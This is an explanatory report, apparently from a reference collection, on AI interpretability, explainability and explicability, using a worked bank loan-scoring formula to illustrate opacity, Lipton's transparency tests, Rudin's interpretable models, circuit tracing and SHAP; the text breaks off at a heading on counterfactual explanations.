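# Interpretability, explainability and explicability of AI systems

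## Why AI decisions are hard to account for, and who needs an account

Interpretability, explainability and explicability are three names for the demand that people be able to understand artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Interpretability concerns what a person can follow in a system's workings. Explainability concerns the account of those workings that someone can get, perhaps with help. Explicability is an ethical principle that also requires openness and a person who answers for the result. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) trace research on explaining data-driven programs back to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, which applied hand-written rules.

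Lenders, employers and parole boards use AI to assess people, and those who are turned down ask why. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) points out that a rejected credit card applicant who asks "why?" is requesting a justification as well as a cause. The bank could truthfully reply that the applicant's score was below a threshold, but the applicant would still not know whether the bank had used the right criteria or had lowered scores for foreigners.

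### What a model is

The part of an AI system that produces the answer is the model. It turns inputs (facts about a case) into an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. How it does so depends on its parameters, numbers inside the model that set, among other things, how much each input counts. Take a bank that scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income − 40 × debt ratio − 15 × missed payments

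Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the share of it that goes on repaying debts. The bank grants a loan at a score of 20 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has missed one payment scores 20 + 20 − 20 − 15 = 5, and the bank refuses. Anyone with a pencil can check this. The inputs are the three facts about the applicant, the output is the score, and the parameters are 20, 0.5, 40 and 15. (The cut-off is not one of them, although it also happens to be 20. The bank's managers chose it and could move it tomorrow without touching the model.)

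Someone at the bank might have picked the parameters by hand. More often they come from training, in which a program goes through the records of past borrowers and adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit what those borrowers went on to do. Zednik (2019), who also uses a loan-risk system as an example in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the data, but typically not the final parameter values.

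A model with four parameters is easy to account for, because its developers can read the values after training. A modern neural network may have billions of parameters, and the effect of one depends on many others. Zednik argues that even a developer who can look up every value will find it almost impossible to understand or predict how the network turns a given input into an output.

Suppose a second bank feeds the same data into a black box, a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow because it is secret or too complex. The same applicant submits the same three figures and gets the same refusal, but this time there is no line of arithmetic to check. An observer can see only the inputs and outputs. Sokol and Flach argue that systems fall on a spectrum rather than simply being black boxes or not, and that a system's place on it depends partly on what the observer already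 knows.

### Secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, and most later writers start from her list. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the technical illiteracy of people who cannot read code, and the gap between how machine-learning algorithms process data and how humans reason.

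Secrecy can make even the simplest model a black box. If the first bank keeps its formula secret, the applicant is no better off than at the second. Müller calls this "shallow opacity", because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to. The German credit bureau Schufa has faced this complaint for years. Critics called its score a "Blackbox", according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), and in October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice was examining how much of the calculation Schufa had to explain to the people it scored.

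By then, Schufa had changed its approach. In March 2026 it announced a score that consumers were supposed to be able to follow, with 12 criteria instead of about 100. Reporters at the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* then found other models still in use alongside it, including a separate score for mortgages, as Hesse recounts in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026). ntv called these scores invisible in the headline of its *Bericht* (2026). Since 20 November 2026 Schufa has had to disclose what influences its score most, Schaaf writes in *Schufa* (2026). The episode suggests asking whether a published formula, including the first bank's, is the one that decided the case.

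Organisations usually give one of two reasons for keeping their models secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) are sceptical of both in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. One reason is that people would game the system. New York City's school officials, for instance, cite this risk, along with trade secrecy, to explain why they don't disclose details of their admissions lottery. Cofone and Strandburg reply that disclosure invites serious gaming only where the score is a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about and people can change their inputs easily enough without becoming more deserving of a favourable decision.

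The loan formula shows how narrow that is. An applicant who learns of it and pays off debts gets a better score but also becomes a safer borrower, so the bank loses nothing. No one can change a missed payment already on record. Leaving a private loan out of the paperwork would be gaming, but an applicant could easily think of that without knowing the formula.

The other reason is trade secrecy, because competitors could copy a model without having paid to develop it. Cofone and Strandburg take this more seriously for products sold ready-made on the market, and hardly at all where a public body has built its own system or paid for a bespoke one. Their larger worry is that the organisation asking for secrecy is also the one that would have to answer for any errors or bias that disclosure revealed.

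Openness alone does not help people who cannot understand what is disclosed. If the second bank published its code and every parameter, few applicants or loan officers could make use of them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes such a system as transparent in principle but opaque in practice, and adds that "illiteracy" is too narrow a term for the problem. A loan officer who could work through the files in a month, but has only ten minutes for each applicant, cannot use them either.

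Even engineers can find neural networks too complex to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between how a trained network arrives at its predictions and how training produced that network, either of which engineers may not understand. The applicant's complaint is about a prediction, but an engineer who wants to stop the next version from going wrong in the same way has reason to care about the training. The obstacles to understanding training resemble those scientists meet in complex natural systems, such as tiny differences at the start that have large effects.

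Researchers disagree about how permanent this kind of opacity is. Müller thinks some of it is "deep", meaning that no expert could remove it even with the best efforts. Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, thinks removing it is impossible only in practice, because time, money and computing power are limited, so better methods of analysis can reduce the opacity.

Cofone and Strandburg observe that the decision-maker chooses the type of model, and that a more explainable one often performs only slightly worse. The second bank, for example, chose a black box for a problem with three inputs. Even with an inscrutable model, a bank can disclose the objective it set, the data it used for training, and how often the model errs for different groups of people. The applicant still wouldn't learn why she was refused, but an outsider could judge whether the bank should be using the model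 at all.

Burrell separated the sources because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to the governance of AI. A court order can open the first bank's drawer, but it cannot make a neural network readable. Conversely, *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that building explanations into a system can help with technical illiteracy and complexity, but that secrecy is harder to solve, and sometimes nobody wants to solve it.

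### Who needs an account

Humphreys defined a process as opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to understanding it. Zednik concludes from this that a system is opaque only to somebody, not in itself. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) distinguishes five roles in a decision such as a loan, which correspond to the developer, the deploying organisation, the domain user, the decision subject and the regulator.

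The developer builds the model and wants to find and repair its faults, which requires looking at its parameters or the patterns they encode. The deploying organisation, here the bank's management, orders the system and supervises its use. It wants to know whether the model does the job and whether using it is legal.

The domain user is the loan officer, who knows lending but is not a machine-learning specialist. In Zednik's example, the system outputs a risk value of 0.794, and an officer who does not know that this is relatively high cannot make a sensible decision with it. Müller sets a more demanding goal, which is that people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, though he does not expect the system to explain its own reasoning. An officer who can only report that "the system has decided" does not meet this goal, however well the model predicts.

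The decision subject is the applicant, who wants to know whether the bank had her facts right, which of them counted against her and what she could do about it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, lists the needs of people in her position as recourse and the means to contest the outcome.

The regulator cares less about her than about everyone in her position. If the model has come to link a foreign place of birth with high risk, the regulator has to detect that link before it can punish the discrimination. Zednik remarks that the metaphor of looking inside the box is misleading for several of these people, because they need to understand things outside it: the incomes, debts and repayments that the model's numbers represent.

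One person can hold several roles. Somebody who picks a film from automatic recommendations is both user and subject, as Cheon notes, but in medicine the doctor uses the output to propose a treatment, which the patient then accepts or declines. When different people hold the roles, the same account may not suit everyone. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of regulators and auditors, whose need for formality can conflict with end users' wish for simplicity.

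Difficulties in explaining AI decisions often start when specialists hand a system over. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) describe engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. The domain users then ask why one variable outranks another, what would happen to the prediction if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data, but the list doesn't contain the answers.

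Specialists have also been the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with people at organisations that used explanation techniques, found that explanations of individual outputs went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who were checking models before release. *Information That Matters* (2024) still judged that explanations rarely met the needs of domain users and decision subjects.

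### One output or the whole model

An account can cover one output or the whole model. For the refused applicant, an account of the one output is that she scored 5 and needed 20, and her missed payment took off 15 points, so the bank would have lent to her if she hadn't missed it. An account of the whole model covers every possible applicant. Each extra 1,000 euros of income adds half a point, each extra 0.1 of debt ratio takes off 4 points, and each missed payment takes off 15. One missed payment therefore weighs as much as 30,000 euros of yearly income. The applicant may have little use for that fact, but a regulator might well ask the bank to justify it.

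People can need different kinds of explanation at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor using a system that assesses patients' risks. She wants an overview of the system when she starts using it, and its reasoning about a particular patient when she treats them.

At the first bank, the same line of arithmetic explains both the individual decision and how the model works in general. At the second, explaining one may not explain the other. A clerk there might resubmit the application without the missed payment and see the refusal turn into an approval. He would learn that the missed payment mattered in this case, but not how the model treats missed payments in general, because when a model's parameters interact, a fact that changes one decision may make no difference to the next. Likewise, if a specialist established that debt ratio matters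 most on average across the bank's customers, the bank could not conclude that debt ratio was the reason for this applicant's refusal.

Authors use the three terms differently, and Sokol and Flach list all three among seventeen words that the literature often treats as interchangeable. In this report, each term corresponds to a question that the refused applicant could ask either bank. Interpretability corresponds to "Can I follow the model?", explainability to "Can someone give me an account of it?", and explicability to "Can I challenge the decision and hold someone responsible for it?"

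## Interpretability: following the model itself

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its outputs by examining the model itself. Anyone who can multiply can see how the first bank's loan formula produces a score, and the formula is highly interpretable by any common definition. Researchers disagree about what makes it interpretable, and the disagreement starts to matter once a model has more than four parameters.

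### What researchers mean by the word

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the loosest of the main definitions: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". It doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, so it covers much of what falls under explainability. The second bank could meet it by attaching a clear enough explanation to its black box. Doshi-Velez and Kim were more concerned with how to check a claim that a model is interpretable. They suggested, for example, giving people an explanation and an input and seeing whether they can predict the output.

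*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) sets a stricter condition, under which users of an interpretable system must be able to see, study and understand how the mathematics turns inputs into outputs. The bank must therefore disclose its formula, and users must know enough to follow it. The paper suggests comparing the weights in such a formula to see which inputs matter most, but this can mislead when the inputs are in different units. In the loan formula, debt ratio has a weight of 40 and income only 0.5, yet raising an applicant's income from 30,000 to 80,000 euros adds 25 points, while cutting the debt ratio from 0.6 to 0.2 adds only 16.

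Cynthia Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can work everywhere, because what counts as interpretable depends on the field. She writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For example, lenders know that a missed payment is never a good sign, so a bank could rule out any model in which one more missed payment raises the credit score. A stricter constraint would limit the model to a handful of inputs, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin calls models designed this way inherently interpretable.

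Not everyone keeps to these meanings. Rogha concludes in *Explain to Decide* (2023) that interpretability answers "why?" and explainability "how?", although Doran and his co-authors tie interpretability to how a system works. Rudin and colleagues complain in their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa.

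### Lipton's tests, applied to the loan score

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several ideas and that anyone who uses it should say which one is meant. He separated three ways in which people can understand how a model works: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. (Lipton groups them under "transparency", a word that elsewhere usually means openness about a system.)

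A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. Suppose an applicant earns 60,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and has missed one payment:

20 + (0.5 × 60) − (40 × 0.3) − (15 × 1) = 20 + 30 − 12 − 15 = 23

The bank lends to her. The sum takes three multiplications and three additions or subtractions, so the formula passes easily.

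Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation. Applicants know what income, debts and missed payments are, and the 15 is the number of points deducted for each missed payment. The 20 at the start is odder, because it is the score of someone with no income, debts or missed payments, and it equals the cut-off. An applicant who earns 1,000 euros a year, with no debts or missed payments, therefore scores 20.5 and gets the loan. The bank presumably did not intend this, and a reader who asks what each part of the formula does will quickly find it.

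Lipton warns against reading too much into such weights. A model may link flu vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Similarly, if the bank added recent unemployment to its formula, training might shift part of the 15-point penalty onto the new input. The penalty is exactly what the formula applies, but it does not measure how risky a missed payment is in itself.

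Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. Suppose the bank has settled every parameter except the penalty for a missed payment. Its records suggest that a past borrower with one missed payment should have lost 11 points, and another with two should have lost 32. No single penalty fits both, so the training program looks for the one with the smallest total of squared errors:

- A penalty of 14 is off by 3 and 4, and 9 + 16 = 25.
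- A penalty of 15 is off by 4 and 2, and 16 + 4 = 20.
- A penalty of 16 is off by 5 and 0, and 25 + 0 = 25.

Plotted on a graph, the totals form a bowl with its lowest point at 15. A mathematician can prove that the program will end up there wherever it starts. Lipton points out that nobody could guarantee this for the training of deep neural networks, even though the training worked well.

Later authors have changed this last test. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding the procedure that leads from input to output. A program that finds the most similar past borrower and copies that borrower's result would pass, however many borrowers it had to search.

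*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the tests as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems wrong, because a simulatable model may not be decomposable. If the bank published its formula but labelled the inputs A, B and C, an applicant who received her three values could still do the sum without knowing what the inputs meant.

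### A thousand nodes and 300 variables

The tests' results differ more for larger models. A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as "More than two missed payments?", in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. An evenly grown tree might have 1,023 nodes, made up of 511 questions and 512 decisions, but reaching a decision about any one applicant takes only nine questions.

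A loan officer could follow one case through the tree in a minute but could never hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one that depends on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single output. The tree is decomposable, since every question is in plain words. Its training is less reassuring because, as Rudin acknowledges, a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin counts this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most readable of several equally accurate trees, but an officer who has just learned the old tree may see having to learn a new one as a drawback.

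Some trees are larger than they need to be. According to Rudin, older training methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Researchers can also cap the size in advance, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does by limiting the depth of its trees. If a model has to be large, its form can still keep the individual reasons short. Rudin describes a lender whose model has hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused client needs to see only one ground that applies to her, but an officer verifying an approval would have to check that none of the hundreds applied.

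A formula of the same kind as the first bank's could instead use 300 engineered variables, which are inputs that specialists construct from raw records because they predict well. One could be the logarithm of the ratio of a customer's 30-day average balance to their 90-day average balance. Working through the formula by hand would take 300 multiplications and 300 additions, or 100 minutes at ten seconds each with no mistakes. Few of the inputs would mean anything to the applicant. The formula would still have algorithmic transparency but would lose most of the other kinds of transparency.

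Lipton concludes that linear models (weighted sums like these) are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. A network usually takes raw or lightly processed data, so people at least know what went in, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to predict as well. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, largely accepts this but replies that every kind of model becomes harder to understand as inputs are added. He argues that interpretability comes in degrees and that a long linear formula keeps some of it. Unlike in the tree or a neural network, adding one unit to variable 212 in such a formula always shifts the score by the same amount for every customer, whatever the other 299 values are.

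How interpretable a model is also depends on the reader. The analyst who devised the balance ratio sees at once that it identifies accounts whose balances are falling, so the formula is more decomposable for her than for the applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect readers' needs to vary with their expertise and the time they have. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) notes that a model seems more interpretable to people who feel they could program it by hand.

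Some researchers have tried to measure interpretability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey in which people answered questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave when one variable moved within a range. The share of correct answers served as a measure of simulatability and decomposability. Separate experiments are needed to test whether readable models lead to better decisions.

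### Whether readable models predict worse

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models are always less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In such data, as in the loan records, each column stands for something a person would recognise. If the trade-off were real, a bank or hospital would have to accept more mistakes in order to use an interpretable model.

The best-known example in Rudin's paper is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.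 The model was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

Short models also make typing errors less likely. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and it might well be readable if its owner published it. Matching it therefore does not show that three rules can match the best black box. Rudin has more direct evidence from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms'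 performance differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then correct.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one, to explain why accurate simple models might be common. Past records are finite and noisy, so many different models may fit them about equally well. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that a person can understand. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular dataset.

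Finding one can be laborious. CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 34 per cent of cases wrong comes to 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that gets 30 per cent wrong comes to 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the program keeps the shorter list and gives up four points of accuracy. Rudin's claim amounts to saying that, on structured data, seven more rules seldom buy that much. A bank can check this for itself by training both kinds of model, and Rudin proposes that the law should make sellers of black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

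Images are harder. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains there, and that limiting the number of inputs makes no sense when the inputs are pixels. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, almost every pixel changes, but the picture still shows a sparrow.

As an alternative, Rudin describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. In early trials it was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. People can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine the answer. But the layers of a deep network still calculate the similarities, and nobody can work through those calculations by hand.

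None of Rudin's examples is a model that writes or translates text. Language is hard to capture in a readable model because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. Suppose a formula rates film reviews by adding up a weight for each word, with −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad". It gives "not bad" a score of −3, although the phrase is mild praise. An engineer could add a separate weight for the pair, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, and longer phrases would need weights too. The formula would become as unreadable as a neural network long before it captured ordinary prose.

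### Taking a trained network apart

For language, many specialists therefore accept the network as it is and try to work out afterwards what it has learned. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, resembles reverse-engineering a machine. It grew partly out of decomposability, which Lipton had illustrated with the questions in a tree or the weights in a formula. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, applied the same test to neurons, layers and blocks.

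Studying what each neuron responds to mostly fails to explain large language models, because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method called circuit tracing that avoids this problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the results of applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

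The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the calculations of Haiku's neurons. It had millions of units, called features, and the training penalised it for using more than a few at a time, so each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers labelled features by reading the passages that activated them. Then they gave Haiku a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature pushed other features and the final answer up or down. They drew these influences as a graph, removed the weak ones and grouped similar features together. Finally, they suppressed or replaced some of the features in Haiku itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

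When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Haiku answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A shortcut also led straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, since a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not have responded this way.

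The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It did not analyze attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier words feed into the next one, so it could not show why the model drew on one word and ignored another. The second network also imitated the first imperfectly, which left gaps in the graphs. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to make sense of the graph.

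Specialists also disagree about when such a finding is genuine. A common check is to run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as expected. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some versions of this check can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the copied activity produces the expected output by a route the network does not normally use. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can cover even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. No such dispute arises when a loan applicant checks her score, because the formula she reads is the whole calculation.

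Mechanistic interpretability thus reverses the older meaning of the term. Rudin's models are designed so that a domain user, such as a loan officer, can read them. Nobody can read a language model as built, and specialists need a good deal of labour to recover parts of it later. The graphs they produce mean little to anyone else. Circuit tracing also relies on a stand-in for the original model, which is the feature of post hoc explanations that Rudin distrusts most. To guard against being misled by the stand-in, the researchers run experiments on Haiku itself. Lipton allowed for such mixed cases when he wrote that the line between transparency and post hoc explanation is not absolute.

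### Whether interpretability is the right thing to ask for

In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that the debate has misidentified the problem, because neural networks are already explainable. One of their examples is a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. To explain why it classified an image as dense, a specialist can list the input numbers, every weight and connection, and the rule that the most probable class wins. The classification can be deduced from that list. The list is far too long for anyone to take in, but in their view it is still an explanation, because complexity only makes an explanation harder to understand.

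For Erasmus and his co-authors, people interpret an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. A specialist might narrow the explanation to one patient, or approximate it by pointing to the pixels that mattered most. She might also train a decision tree to imitate the network, though for useful networks such trees tend to be very large, and pruning them makes them less accurate. On this view, the second bank already has an explanation of its refusal, consisting of several million multiplications, but the applicant lacks an interpretation of it.

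Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction artificial. They argue that if explanations were so easy to produce, computer scientists would not be working so hard on them. Researchers usually begin with a model they do not understand, not with an explanation they want to simplify. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat interpretability and explainability as one thing, defined through understanding. Their criticism of the vocabulary is fair, since few people would call a printout of every weight an explanation. Erasmus and his co-authors are still right that having the complete calculation is not enough.

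Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, goes further and doubts that interpretability deserves so much attention. She argues first that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical property such as a small number of inputs captures it. Second, people usually want interpretability for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and there are often other ways to achieve that purpose. For instance, a regulator could look for discrimination using the second bank's error rates for different groups, which the bank can disclose without revealing how the model works. Krishnan argues that people who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem.

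Räz answers the complaint about meaning. He agrees that no single definition covers every model, but shows that for a particular class, such as linear formulas or small trees, it is possible to state quite exactly what a reader can grasp. In response to the second complaint, Beisbart and Räz suggest that understanding may be valuable in itself, and that interpretability, like money, may be a means to many ends at once. Grote's position in *The Allure of Simplicity* is closer to Krishnan's. He considers opacity in medical AI a problem insofar as it may make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the setting it came from, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

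Krishnan's advice works best when people know what they are worried about and can measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability is needed when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. The first bank might never have thought to test its formula on someone who earns 1,000 euros a year, and if nobody that poor had applied, the bank would not have found the mistake in its records either.

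Lipton recounts a more serious case, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched past outcomes, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. The rule would therefore have improved the model's score on an accuracy test using the same records. A doctor who could read the rule would have seen that using it to decide who needed urgent care would deny patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

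## Explainability: giving someone an account of the system

Explainability is the capacity of a system, alone or with an explainer's help, to be made understandable to a given audience for a given purpose. The doctor in Lipton's example could catch the asthma rule because she could read it, but the second bank's applicant has no rule to read, so she depends on a person or program to tell her why the bank refused her.

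### Who explains what to whom

In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and ran a workshop with philosophers and psychologists to develop a definition that software engineers could use. They define a system as explainable to an addressee, with respect to some aspect of the system and in some context, if and only if there is an explainer whose information enables the addressee to understand that aspect in that context.

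Whether the second bank's system is explainable therefore depends on the audience, the aspect being explained and the context. The aspect might be the model's parameters, its criteria for a decision, its accuracy or its purpose, and the context includes the time available and what is at stake. The system's error rates may be explainable to a regulator, but its reasons for refusing the applicant may not be explainable to her.

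The explanation can come from a person or from software other than the system itself. Chazette and colleagues mostly have software in mind, but their definition requires only an entity that gives the information, so a loan officer, a debt adviser or a specialist with a laptop would qualify. The first bank's formula comes with no explanation, but it is explainable to any applicant who can find someone to go through the arithmetic with her. A system can become explainable without being changed, if a specialist finds a better method of analysis, and can stop being explainable when the only employee who understood it retires.

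By this definition, explainability depends on whether the addressee understands, which researchers can measure with questionnaires or usability tests. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, uses a weaker definition: the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. Zhong adds that giving such an account does not guarantee that the recipient will make sense of it. If a bank sent every refused applicant a careful letter full of technical terms they couldn't understand, it would meet Zhong's definition but not the first one.

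Neither definition explicitly requires the account to be true, but *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) does. It defines a model as explainable if there is a representation of it that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience understands and serves its purpose. The representation only has to exist, so a model can be explainable before anyone has explained it. The representation must also match the model even where the model is wrong about the world, so a correct account of the first bank's formula would include the rule that lets someone on 1,000 euros a year borrow.

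Merry and colleagues divide every explanation into a claim and the evidence for it, and the two can be at different technical levels. A patient can understand the claim that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist checks the trials. In the same way, the second bank could tell an applicant that a missed payment counts for more when debts are high, and give the regulator's specialists the test results.

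In software engineering, *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and concludes that an explanation should consist of provably correct information that measurably helps its audience understand. It presents as new the idea that the system giving the explanation may differ from the one being explained. In its example, a smart coffee machine ignores Bob's order, and an app on his phone later tells him that the machine was cleaning itself. But Chazette and colleagues had already allowed for this by requiring only that "an entity" give the explanation.

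The demand for proof makes more difference. Leue and colleagues think engineers can meet it because they design such machines from models and can deduce the explanation from those models. That works for a coffee machine, but nobody has a comparable blueprint of what a trained neural network does, so most of what people now call explanations of black boxes would not qualify by this standard. Merry and colleagues are more lenient and accept experiments as well as proofs, as long as the audience accepts the method.

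Many authors don't say which of these meanings they intend. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that adjust their own behaviour while running, and found that only 56 defined explainability, explicitly or implicitly.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method, or the system itself, produces afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method, relies on Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the partners. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes SHAP as computing how much each input contributed to the difference between a given output and the model's average output.

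The first bank has no need of the method, but its formula shows what the numbers mean. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and has missed 0.2 payments. Her score is 20 + 25 − 12 − 3 = 30. The refused applicant earned 40,000 euros, had a debt ratio of 0.5, had missed one payment and scored 5, which is 25 points lower. For a formula of this kind, each contribution is the weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average:

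- Income: 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5
- Debt ratio: −40 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −8
- Missed payments: −15 × (1 − 0.2) = −12

The three contributions add up to −25, and the missed payment is the main reason. But that ranking depends on the comparison. Someone with the refused applicant's income but no debts or missed payments would score 40. Measured against that person, the contributions are 0, −20 and −15, and debt becomes the main reason. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first accounts for her scoring below average, and the second for her scoring below someone with a clean record. If a letter gives her the numbers, she also needs to know which comparison they are based on.

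With a black box, the program has no weights to multiply, so it has to work from outputs. Suppose the second bank's model would give an applicant with her income 30 if she had no debts or missed payments, 24 with her debts only, 20 with her missed payment only, and 4 with both. The cut-off is again 20. The program adds the two facts one at a time, in both orders, and records how far the output falls each time.

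If the debts come first, they take off 6 points (from 30 to 24), and the missed payment then takes off 20 (from 24 to 4). If the missed payment comes first, it takes off 10 and the debts then take off 16. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

- Debts: (−6 − 16) ÷ 2 = −11
- Missed payment: (−20 − 10) ÷ 2 = −15

The two contributions add up to −26, the full fall from 30 to 4. But the averaging hides how the model works. On their own, the debts lower the applicant's score by 6 points and the missed payment lowers it by 10, so if the effects were additive, she would have scored 14 instead of 4. The model subtracts the other 10 points because she has both problems at once, and the method assigns half of this interaction to each.

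A quite different model, which always deducts 11 points for these debts and 15 for the missed payment, would have the same Shapley values:

| Applicant has | Second bank's model | Model that always deducts 11 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 30 | 30 |
| Debts only | 24 | 19 |
| Missed payment only | 20 | 15 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Paying off her debts would bring the applicant to 20 points, and she would get the loan. But if she sees only −11 and −15, she might reasonably work out that it would bring her to 15, five points short. The calculation is correct, but she would be mistaking the numbers for a description of how the model responds to changes.

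Merry and colleagues give a similar example from medicine. Someone may know exactly how a model turns age into one risk factor and blood pressure into another, but not whether it adds or multiplies them. They would accept Shapley values as evidence for a claim about a model, but not as an explanation on their own.

Larger models bring practical difficulties. Ten inputs can come in more than three million orders, so programs sample or take shortcuts, and some versions of SHAP use the structure of the model they explain. Programs also usually can't delete an input, so they replace its value with values from other applicants. This can produce applicants unlike any in the training data, such as a student with a mortgage as large as a surgeon's. Zhong points out that if the model behaves unreliably on such altered cases, any explanation based on them rests on weak evidence.

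### What would have changed the answer

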